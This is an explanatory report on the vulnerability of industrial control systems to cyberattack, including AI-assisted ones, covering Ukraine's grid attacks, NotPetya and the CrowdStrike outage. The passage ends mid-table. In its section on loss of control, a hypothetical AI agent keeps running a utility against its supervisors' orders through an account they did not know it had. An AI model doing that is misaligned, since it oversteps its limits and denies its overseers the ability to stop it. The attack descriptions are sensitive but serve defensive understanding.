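# AI-written cyberattacks and the vulnerability of automated, networked infrastructure

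## How computers run power, water and other infrastructure

Electricity grids, waterworks, pipelines, railways and telephone networks depend on computers that operate physical equipment. A cyberattack on infrastructure interferes with those computers to interrupt a service or wreck machinery. People have attempted such attacks for some twenty years, but most have been nuisances, because damaging a water plant takes different knowledge from breaking into a computer. AI models can find flaws in software and write attack programs, and they can also explain industrial equipment to someone who has never worked with it.

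Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or operate physical equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, includes building automation, transport systems and door-access systems alongside industrial controls. In the water sector alone, the United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

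### From the sensor to the office network

A small pumping station, for example, might lift water from a well to a tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the depth of the water, and a cable carries the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet near the pump. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program that starts the pump if the depth is below two metres and stops it if the depth is above four. The pump motor and the valves are actuators, the parts that turn an electrical signal into movement. This loop can run without a person or an outside network, but its hardware must tolerate damp and heat, last for years and respond within a short, predictable delay. As Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, a utility therefore cannot simply replace the PLC with an ordinary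 computer that has better security.

The operator monitors and controls the station through a screen. Some stations have their own screen on the cabinet door, called a human-machine interface (HMI). In the control room, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from many stations, shows them on a diagram, sounds alarms, and lets the operator start a pump or change the two-metre threshold from thirty kilometres away. The operator rarely sees the tank itself, and if someone alters a reading before it reaches the screen, an empty tank can appear full.

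The next layer serves the whole site. It has a historian, which is a database of past readings, and an engineering workstation, which engineers use to load new programs into the PLCs. The office network, which handles billing and email, is beyond this layer. In the standard Purdue model, sensors and actuators are level 0, PLCs are level 1, SCADA is level 2, and the site-wide machines are level 3. Attackers often target level 3 because its machines exchange data with both the controllers and the office.

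The usual protection is segmentation, which means dividing the network so that access to one part does not give access to another. NIST recommends firewalls with a buffer zone between office and plant networks, separate logins for each, and in some places gateways that let data travel in only one direction. Segmentation is cheaper than rebuilding the equipment, but Rodda and Mavroudis call the result a "walled garden" with a single point of failure, since an intruder who gets in finds controllers with almost no defences of their own. Segmentation is also often missing. GAO's 2024 review of the water sector found plant and office systems without proper separation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EPA Told to Address Cyber Risks to Water Systems*.

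Few operators would notice an intruder in their networks. Dragos, an industrial security company, estimates that fewer than 10 percent of operational technology (OT) networks worldwide have any network monitoring (Sivesind, 2026, *OT/ICS Report*). Of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025, 30 percent began with someone suspecting that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack.

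### Why the controllers are online

Early OT was isolated, ran on specialised hardware and used communication protocols (the rules by which machines exchange messages) that other systems could not interpret. Then owners wanted plant data in their business systems and engineers wanted to work remotely, so manufacturers moved to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that many current PLCs contain a web server and can send readings straight to a cloud service. Each added feature brings more software that can contain flaws.

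Water utilities had particularly good reasons to connect their equipment. Their pumps and tanks are spread over large areas, and a technician who can restart a pump from a laptop avoids a long drive. Hinchman lists workforce shortages among the sector's problems, which presumably makes remote control more attractive. At remote wells, pump houses and electrical substations, a cellular modem may be the only practical link. In many cases the equipment vendor or a contractor installed the modem, and the utility has no record of it. So a device can be internet-exposed, meaning reachable from the public internet, without its owner knowing.

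Water utilities are also short of money and attention for cybersecurity. Hinchman notes that they must pay for it from the same budget they use to meet their legal duty to deliver clean water. US law does not require wastewater plants or certain drinking water systems to assess their cyber risk. Some staff in small or rural systems told GAO's interviewers, or were reported to believe, that nobody would bother to attack them, a belief that made more sense when attackers had to pick targets one at a time.

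### Unchecked commands and old hardware

Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, dates from 1979 (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025, *All that Glitters is not Gold*). A basic Modbus message tells a controller to report or change a value, and contains nothing that proves who sent it. This was reasonable on an isolated cable in a locked building, because only someone inside the plant could send a message. When the same controller is connected through a modem with a public address, it can't distinguish a stranger's commands from the operator's.

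A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use through a program called an exploit. The manufacturer fixes it with an update called a patch. But a controller that accepts anyone's command is working as its designers intended, so there may be nothing to patch. OT also has ordinary vulnerabilities, and patching them is slow. Rodda and Mavroudis found exposed devices running firmware with critical flaws that had been public for years, and they conjecture that owners put off updates to avoid downtime. Owners may also have no patch to install, since 26 percent of the 2025 security advisories that Dragos examined offered none.

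Protocols that verify who sent a message have existed since the early 2000s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) interviewed plant owners to learn why so few use them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Some protective equipment in electrical substations must deliver a message within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that checking a digital signature would take too long on a weak processor. The checks also rely on certificates, digital identity documents that expire, and several operators worried that an expired certificate would make a controller drop a critical safety message. Many also assumed that security meant encrypting all traffic, which would make faults harder to trace, but CISA says that signing alone proves where a command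 came from and leaves it readable.

These worries are mostly sensible for someone whose job is to keep the water running. The problem also lasts a long time because industrial equipment can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino. The equipment is expensive, it works, and replacing it means stopping the process. A controller that a utility bought in 2026, and that doesn't check who sent a command, could still be running a pump in the 2050s.

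### Getting in and doing damage

In November 2023 a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into the PLC that switches the pumps at a remote station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to Censys' *Research Report* (2024), the controller was exposed to the internet and was a model that ships with a default password. The intruders put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Workers halted pumping at the station and ran the system by hand, and the disruption was minor.

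In an attack on an Israeli food producer, one of about forty industrial incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026, the intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but that few attackers knew which valve positions would destroy a compressor. ZionSiphon, a piece of malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, failed because its developers lacked that kind of knowledge and basic competence. A logic error made it delete itself before doing anything, and the developers had never finished the function that was supposed to raise chlorine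 levels.

An attacker needs more than knowledge of the process. Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system that shuts equipment down when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range, regardless of the main controller's commands. Some controllers have a physical key switch, which NIST advises leaving in the "run" position except while an engineer is reprogramming the device. Utilities can also run equipment by hand, on site, without the control network. According to Hinchman, water utilities in California, New Jersey and Nevada temporarily did this after attacks with ransomware (malicious software that locks up computers until the victim pays). Manual operation requires enough people who know how to do it, and a utility that installed remote control because it was short of staff may not be able to sustain it for long.

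An attacker who has broken into a control system still needs to understand refrigeration engineering to destroy a compressor. This gives real but limited protection, because an attacker can lock owners out of a controller by changing its password, or wipe its settings, without that knowledge. The campaign that hit the food producer did both. Determined attackers can also get the engineering expertise they need. Dragos reported that during 2025 some groups were copying configuration files and alarm data to learn how particular processes work, and that groups skilled at breaking in were handing their access over to groups with industrial expertise.

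An AI model might supply some of that expertise to an attacker who lacks the time and partners to develop it. In early 2026, an attacker in the network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal when a model identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attempt to get through the gateway failed. Help Net Security treats the incident as a sign that attackers are beginning to get the expertise they lacked. That seems about half right, because the model found a target the attacker had not known about, but recognising a gateway takes far less knowledge than working out how to ruin the pumps behind it.

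### Two ways to lose control

"Loss of control" has two meanings in this field. One is loss of operator control, in which the people running a plant can no longer command it or see its true state. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports that in July 2026 intruders changed the passwords on exposed controllers at American water utilities and locked the operators out. A false reading on a SCADA screen is also a loss of operator control, and arguably worse than a lockout, because the operators may not know it has happened.

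Loss of human control over AI means that an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Suppose a water utility tells an AI agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input) to reduce its electricity bill. The agent lets tanks run low in the daytime. Its supervisors tell it to stop, but it continues through an account they did not know it could use. The utility has lost control of the AI, but it still controls the plant if the control room can start the pumps by hand.

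The reverse combination, in which a human attacker takes control of a plant from its operators without any AI, is much more familiar. The Monterrey intrusion fits neither combination. The model followed the intruder's instructions, which makes it a case of misuse, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever saw anything behind the gateway.

Whichever kind of control fails, the harm can spread beyond one site. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. CODESYS, a software package that runs the control programs inside PLCs from more than 500 manufacturers, creates this risk because a single flaw in it can affect equipment that looks unrelated. Contractors add to the risk by repeating one configuration, mistakes included, at every site they equip. In a cascading failure, the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on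 it. The loss of a water supply could start a cascade, because hospitals need water to treat patients and many power stations need it for steam and cooling.

### Counting exposed devices

The danger of a shared weakness depends partly on how many devices strangers can reach over the internet. Companies such as Shodan and Censys estimate this by sending requests to addresses across the internet and storing the replies, which often include the device's make, model and software version. Anyone, including attackers, can search the results for a modest fee. Recent counts of reachable devices differ by more than a factor of two.

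| Source | Period | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | published 2025 | 68,243 | devices in Shodan's records, 15 protocols |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024–25 | about 150,000 | addresses that completed an exchange in one of 17 protocols, decoys included |
| Umbelino | 2025 | about 180,000 | different addresses seen per month, 15 protocols |
| Censys | early 2026 | about 134,000 | hosts running industrial services and tools |

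Much of the disagreement over how many controllers are exposed comes from how they are counted. After the July 2026 attacks, Censys reported 2,945 exposed hosts in the United States for one American brand of controller, Rockwell, while the security company Flare found 1,610. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026), a Flare analysis, explains why such counts differ. One site often has several addresses, and a sample of 434 hosts came down to 285 likely installations. Roughly a third of the hosts in Censys' worldwide data were modems with a controller somewhere behind them. Connections also drop in and out, so a single snapshot found 1,512 controllers and a month of collecting found 2,810. Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that between 1,600 and 2,100 distinct Rockwell installations in the United States are reachable at any given moment.

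Umbelino and Cheek disagree about how often industrial devices change address, which affects how to read the table. Umbelino holds that they change often. If so, a monthly tally counts some devices twice. Cheek tracked serial numbers and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had appeared at more than one address. If that is typical, the extra devices in a monthly tally are mostly real ones that a snapshot misses. Cheek's evidence is more direct, but it covers one brand in one country.

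Some apparent industrial systems are honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to attract and study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues judged that honeypots made up about 15 percent of these systems in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025. For some protocols the share reached 92 percent. This makes trends in the number of real devices hard to trust. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports a rise of about 4 percent since 2024, from 129,000 hosts to 134,000. A rise of ten percentage points in the honeypot share would mean about 13,000 more honeypots, so the number of real devices could have fallen while the total rose. Umbelino's figures were roughly flat through 2025. The safest reading is that years of published flaws and hacking campaigns have barely reduced the exposure, as Geller (2026) writes in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*.

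The scans also miss devices behind a mobile carrier's shared addresses, and most scans skip the protocol that some of the oldest controllers use. They cannot show whether a device has a password, or whether it runs a city's pumps or an office block's heating. About half of the devices in Umbelino's count respond to one of two protocols, Modbus or one for managing commercial buildings. Censys, Flare and Umbelino's employer, Bitsight, all sell services for finding exposed equipment and could benefit from high counts, though Cheek's corrections mostly lower the numbers.

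Which networks the exposed devices are on may matter more than exactly how many there are. Censys finds about 70 percent of exposed industrial hosts on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration records name the telephone company instead of the utility. A researcher who spots an exposed pump controller there can often warn only the telephone company, which has no authority over the device, but an attacker can target it without knowing who owns it.

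Attacks on infrastructure therefore vary in how exposed the system is, what the attacker can do once inside, and how much harm follows, and these can vary independently. The Aliquippa controller was about as exposed as a device can be, but the harm was slight because the intruders did little and the staff could run the pumps by hand. AI models most directly affect what the attacker can do. The harm depends much more on the plant's safety systems and spare equipment, and on whether anyone is near enough to turn a valve.

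## Ukraine, 2015 to 2022: malware against the power grid, and NotPetya

Investigators have confirmed three cases of Russian hackers cutting off electricity in Ukraine, in 2015, 2016 and 2022, according to Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*. Another attempt in 2022 failed. Investigators attribute all four attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The last of the four came about seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, so together they give a fair idea of what a skilled state team could do to a power grid without AI.

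If anything, they overstate the attackers' abilities, because a team attacking an unfamiliar country would probably have found it harder. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer points out that the hackers shared a language with their targets, that Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and that many Ukrainian plants relied on Russian technology.

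### December 2015: the operators' own screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut power at three regional electricity companies within half an hour by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, some for up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, counts at least 27 substations and suggests that the total was probably higher, which it must have been, since one of the three companies alone reported 30.

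The intruders had begun around March. They emailed infected documents to office staff, collected passwords from the computers of people who opened them, and used the passwords to log in to the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections. Those connections apparently required only a password. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign of an exploit in the operation.

The intruders seem to have spent most of the nine months learning how the companies' systems worked. Each company used a different system for managing its lines, so the intruders had to understand three sets of operator screens. They also wrote corrupt firmware for the small converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment, and they almost certainly tested it beforehand, probably on their own hardware.

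On the day of the attack, the intruders took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers through the ordinary controls. To make recovery harder, they used the corrupt firmware to disable the converters, so the control room could not have closed the breakers even if it had regained its workstations. They also erased workstations and servers with a wiper (malware that destroys data so that machines stop working). At one or more of the companies, they had changed the backup power supply's settings so that the company's own premises would lose electricity too. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages or finding out what had happened.

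The attackers caused the blackout manually, one screen at a time, after using malware to get in. The malware also slowed the repairs, but SANS and E-ISAC examined the programs and concluded that none of them could have caused the outage. Some accounts credit the malware with the blackout. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a less detailed account from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, states that malware disconnected a substation.

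The three companies made good targets because their substations were automated enough for attackers to open the breakers remotely. They recovered because staff could still work without the automation. According to CCDCOE, operators at the substations switched to manual mode and restored supply. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's consumers lost power, and only briefly.

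### December 2016: what Industroyer automated

The next attack hit a larger target, Pivnichna, a 330-kilovolt transmission substation just outside Kyiv. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, the units that control its breakers went offline, and part of the city lost power. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) times the outage from 11:53 p.m. to 1:05 a.m. Kovalchuk, of the grid operator Ukrenergo, put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what Kyiv uses at night, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Engineers switched to manual mode and began restoring power within half an hour.

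This time a program sent the commands. The security company ESET named it Industroyer, and Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE. *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017), ESET's analysis, describes parts that ran in sequence. At a preset date and time, a launcher started a module that sent switching commands to substation equipment. An hour or two later, it started a wiper, which left the computer unable to restart and deleted the configuration files that engineers would want for rebuilding the control system. Industroyer had modules for four standard industrial protocols, so the same launcher could work with several kinds of equipment.

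Industroyer therefore removed the need for a person to find a breaker on the operator's screen and click on it. Several infected computers could act at the same preset time. Two of the modules could also search the network or the infected machine for equipment to command.

The other two modules used protocols that identify each switch and sensor by a number, so the attackers had to supply the right numbers or a range for the program to try. They also had to work out which protocol the substation used and put the matching module on a computer that could reach the equipment. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, a reconstruction from the victim's logs, notes that two of the four protocols are rare in North America, where utilities generally use one that Industroyer could not handle. The program's main remote-control component contained an internal address from one organisation's network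 and would have been useless anywhere else without changes. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested the malware without access to the specialised equipment. The modules also did not work out which breakers mattered most to the city, which was left to the people who chose the substation.

The intruders also broke in manually, which took far longer than the attack itself. Slowik thinks the break-in may have begun with deceptive emails in January 2016. The intruders were in the office network by October at the latest and reached the control network on 1 December. On 12 December they started mapping it in earnest, trying a single administrator's password on more than a hundred machines. They distributed Industroyer on about 16 and 17 December. Apart from the final payload they used almost no malware, and Slowik writes that their methods would be familiar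 "even to a junior penetration tester", meaning a beginner at breaking into networks to test their security. A utility that monitored its control network would have had more than two weeks to notice the intruders, but the Dragos estimate suggests that few utilities would have been monitoring theirs.

One part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. The intruders had a tool to freeze protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and trip a breaker before equipment burns. It exploited a flaw in Siemens relays that the company had patched in 2015. But the programmer had written the network addresses backwards, so the tool sent its messages to machines that didn't exist.

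The failed tool, which was meant to disable protective relays, may have been the most dangerous part of the plan. In 2018 Slowik treated it as one more way to slow recovery. A later Dragos paper describes the blackout as only the first step towards an attack on the grid's protection, and SecurityWeek reports Slowik's revised view that the attackers wanted wider outages and physical destruction. Roughly, engineers who had lost their screens would hurry to reconnect lines by hand, without knowing that the relays were disabled, and any fault on those lines could then wreck equipment. On this reading, the attackers were counting on the same manual restoration that brought the power back. This infers their intentions from a tool that never worked, but the inference is reasonable because there is little point in disabling relays just to keep breakers open when they are already open.

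Industroyer caused less disruption than the intruders of 2015 had caused by hand, with an outage that lasted a little over an hour. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' first analysis of the malware, warned that it was a framework its makers could use against other countries' grids. A successor became publicly known more than five years after the outage, but its target was again in Ukraine.

### The two attempts of 2022

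In April 2022, Sandworm tried to cut power in Ukraine with Industroyer2, the successor to Industroyer, but defenders stopped the attack. The group had infected a Ukrainian energy company's network in February, before the full-scale invasion, according to GZERO Media's *Why hasn't Ukraine suffered a debilitating Russian cyberattack*. Industroyer2 was much smaller than the original. It had no wiper module and used a single grid protocol, according to Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis*.

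The October attempt worked. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security company Mandiant's investigation. The attackers were in the victim's network by June and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. They used a utility that came with the SCADA software, rather than grid malware, and gave it a list of commands that probably told the substations to open their breakers. The victim was running an old, unsupported version of the software. The attackers relied on an interface that the manufacturer had switched off in versions shipped since 2014, so an upgrade might well have closed this route.

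Proska and colleagues estimate that the attackers developed the industrial part of the operation in as little as two months. The attackers may then have held it back for up to three weeks. They launched it on 10 October, as Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the victim's city. The investigators say they lack the evidence to prove a link.

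Two days later the attackers released a wiper in the victim's office network. It did not affect the SCADA machine, where it would have helped them most, although they had been deleting evidence there by other means. Proska and colleagues suspect that different people or teams were not coordinating.

Little has been published about the effect. SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports an outage of less than a day. Mandiant did not publish how many customers were affected or how crews restored the supply. GZERO Media makes the general point that a cyberattack's contribution is hard to isolate amid widespread physical destruction, and this seems a clear example, because missiles were hitting the same kinds of target on the same day.

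| Attack | Known time inside the network | Supply lost | Length of outage | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | about 9 months | 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | staff restored power by hand |
| December 2016 | over 2 months, perhaps 11 | 200 megawatts | about 75 minutes | relay tool misfired; staff restored power by hand |
| April 2022 | about 2 months | none | none | defenders stopped it |
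| October 2022 | about 4 months | not published | less than a day | wiper missed the SCADA machine |

The second column leaves out the time spent writing tools before a break-in, which must have been considerable for Industroyer. Even so, the attackers appear to have become faster. Proska and colleagues see a deliberate move towards lighter tools and fewer separate acts of sabotage in each attack, and attribute it mostly to the pace of war.

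This is close to what Maschmeyer had predicted in arguing that hackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A quick operation leaves less time to study the target, so it is more likely to misfire or do little. A more damaging one needs wider access, which raises the chance of discovery. Maschmeyer later wrote in Lawfare that the evidence from Ukraine since 2022 largely confirms these limits.

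The argument depends on everything else staying equal, including the time a person needs to understand an unfamiliar system and write code for it. AI would undermine that assumption. If a model cut months of study to days, attackers would still face a trade-off, but they could get more of all three than Sandworm could. They would still need access to the target, and their tools could still fail on real equipment in unforeseen ways.

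### Stuxnet, Triton and physical damage

Crews could restore power after each of the three blackouts by closing the open breakers. Attackers who wanted to destroy machinery have needed to know much more about a particular plant.

Stuxnet, the best-known example, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had to know how the centrifuges were arranged and how to make them fail without revealing the sabotage. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that development took five years. Although Stuxnet was carefully targeted, it spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010.

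Triton, malware discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the plant's separate safety system. An attacker who controls that system can remove the last automatic protection against an explosion or toxic release. The intruders made an error that led the safety controllers to shut the plant down, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that Triton took two years but gives no source for the figure.

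So a team could have full access to a plant's most sensitive controllers and still make mistakes about how they behaved. Later tests of AI models on industrial equipment are meant to measure this kind of process knowledge.

### NotPetya

Sandworm's most expensive attack, on 27 June 2017, didn't involve industrial equipment. The group distributed a wiper that became known as NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program used by many companies that paid taxes in the country. Sandworm had broken into the developer's update servers, so the malware looked like a routine update from a trusted supplier.

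Once on a computer, NotPetya spread by itself. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March, and it also collected passwords from the computer's memory and tried them on other machines. Patching was only a partial defence, because one unpatched computer, or one where an administrator had logged in, could give the program access to thousands that were up to date. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the data of victims who paid.

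Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their worldwide networks, and the malware spread through those connections within hours. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost the systems it used to book and track containers. The American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business also suffered badly. Automatic radiation monitoring went down at Chernobyl, so staff took readings by hand. This was a common-mode failure in two layers, first through the accounting program the victims shared and then through their shared operating system.

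The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion across all victims. BlueDot Impact repeats the figure in a sentence about Maersk's week at a standstill, which makes it look like Maersk's loss alone. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg, and the US government has not published the calculation. The companies' own figures are firmer. Maersk put its loss at $200 million to $300 million, FedEx reported about $400 million, and Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. These add up to roughly $2 billion, so most of the $10 billion rests on estimates of other victims' losses. The order of magnitude is believable, but the figure is only a rough estimate.

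NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. It is unclear whether Sandworm misjudged how far the program would spread or didn't care. Once the program was released, the group could not steer or recall it. Maschmeyer lists this loss of control among the standard hazards of such operations and gives the earlier example of the Morris worm of 1988, which disrupted large parts of the early internet although its author meant it as a harmless way to map the network.

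NotPetya copied itself wherever its fixed rules allowed, and its makers had no way to send it new ones. This differs from the loss of human control over AI, because NotPetya did not make plans or resist instructions. A self-spreading program that used an AI model to choose its next step could have both problems.

ESET later published evidence linking NotPetya to Industroyer, and CCDCOE's *Industroyer* lists that evidence among its sources. The same organisation produced both, but Industroyer, a specialised grid weapon, cut power to part of a city for about an hour, while NotPetya, a wiper for ordinary office computers, stopped container terminals on several continents.

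### How often attacks have physical consequences

The imbalance between those two attacks is typical. The yearly count of cyberattacks with physical consequences in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) fell from 76 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. Ransomware gangs carried out a clear majority of such attacks in recent years.

The count includes only attacks that were deliberate, were publicly reported and had a physical effect such as lost production, damaged equipment or injury. The researchers must also agree with high confidence that an attack qualifies. They cover manufacturing, heavy industry, transport, building automation and industrial infrastructure, but leave out hospitals, telephone networks and shops. They also exclude near misses, so the count omits the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, although it disabled control equipment.

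The rules also count many incidents that few people would call attacks on infrastructure. The 2025 list includes newspapers that printed late, an incident at a chocolate factory, delayed parcels in France, and a container ship that ran aground because of GPS jamming. Only seven of the 57 incidents were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining, and another 14 were in transport.

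An attack on office computers counts if it stops physical work. Ginter and colleagues argue that a company with a halted factory has the same problem whichever computers failed. Some owners shut a plant down as a precaution while intruders are in the office network, and others cannot run the plant without an office system such as order processing. Historically, direct interference with OT accounted for about 30 percent of cases. If that share held in 2025, there were around 17 such attacks worldwide that year. Nobody can check this estimate, because 65 percent of the public reports gave too little detail to tell how the attack had disrupted operations, and the researchers have stopped tracking this.

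The count is certainly too low, since companies tend to disclose the legal minimum and reports to regulators usually stay confidential. It is probably not off by a huge factor, because large outages are hard to hide. In addition, in a survey of 330 industrial organisations that Ginter and colleagues cite, only about ten reported an incident in the past year that had degraded or stopped an engineering system, and that figure includes accidents by staff.

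Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways for plant networks, while Hale and Walhof are from a trade publication that keeps a database of incidents. The text repeatedly recommends Waterfall's type of product and calls some such defences "unhackable". Waterfall's commercial interest is a reason to discount the advice, and perhaps the forecast that attacks will soon resume growing at roughly 30 to 60 percent a year. There is less reason to distrust the incident count, because it fell by a quarter in a year when a rise would have been better for sales, and it comes with a full list of incidents that anyone can check.

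The total fell, but attacks by states and by hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) doubled to 14, five of them clearly connected with the war in Ukraine. These attackers set out to cause physical effects, whereas ransomware gangs usually want money and stop factories to get it or by accident. Some successful attacks by states and hacktivists took little skill. Intruders opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant by using controls the owners had left exposed to the internet. As of March 2026, Ginter and colleagues knew of no public report of a fully independent AI attack on industrial equipment. They thought such an attack could bring a jump in the numbers like the one ransomware caused around 2020.

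## Failures without an attacker: the CrowdStrike outage and the Iberian blackout

Ginter and colleagues' count of attacks leaves out two of the largest infrastructure failures of the 2020s because nobody intended them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed more than eight million Windows computers. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in about half a minute. The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure and the blackout was a cascading failure. Together they give an idea of how much harm dependence on such systems can do even without an attacker.

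### One file, eight million crashes

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole machine instead of one program. In 2024, customers could delay updates to the sensor itself, but CrowdStrike sent small data files describing new attack techniques to every machine at once, because protection against a new technique is most useful in its first hours.

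CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a miscount. A sensor version from earlier that year introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed data to those rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for months because no rule used the last field, but the file of 19 July contained one that did. The sensor looked for a twenty-first value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. The program that checked files before release was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file. SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes.

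CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file, so they were unaffected. Windows machines that were switched off at the time were also unaffected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* gives a figure of more than 8 million. The outage was so disruptive because the organisations that pay for this kind of protection are often ones others depend on.

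Many of those organisations had spare computers, but the spares ran the same software. Suppose a hospital has two servers, and each fails on 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, both servers are down on 1 day in 10,000. If half of each server's failures come from software that both run, both are down on about 1 day in 200, and adding a third server with the same software hardly helps. Failures with a shared cause, called common-mode failures, can therefore disable a system even when it has several backups.

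Repair was slow because the sensor loaded early each time Windows started, so a typical machine crashed again before it could download the corrected file. Some machines got the file after many restarts, but most needed a person to start them in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a long recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online compared with before the update. That percentage includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the crashed ones were still down.

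Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and health care among the services affected. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up, and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Both figures are uncertain, because Delta was in a dispute with CrowdStrike over who should pay and the Parametrix estimate comes from a model. That estimate also omits small firms, public bodies and nearly everyone outside the United States, so the worldwide total was presumably higher.

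CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release such files in stages, so that a bad one crashes a few machines before it reaches the rest. Customers at the end of the queue wait longer for protection against new attacks. For most of them the trade-off is probably worthwhile, because a delay of some hours matters only if an attacker uses the new technique on them in that time.

### Thirty-three seconds in Spain

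The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, which European grid operators had never seen bring down a power system. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, presents the official investigation. Forty-nine experts from grid operators and regulators carried it out, led by two chairmen from countries that did not lose power.

Operators keep voltage within limits by managing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, which generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb. In Spain, conventional power stations were supposed to absorb more as the voltage rose. Solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. They were technically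 able to respond to the voltage, but the rules did not require it. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says the Spanish grid operator had been waiting for approval to change those rules.

The voltage had fluctuated unusually since 10:30 that morning. Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, first within Iberia and then between Iberia and the rest of Europe. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. The swings died down, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. It was still within the permitted range a minute before the collapse.

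The table combines the panel's times with those from the Spanish government's own inquiry, which La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, published.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | a transformer in Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
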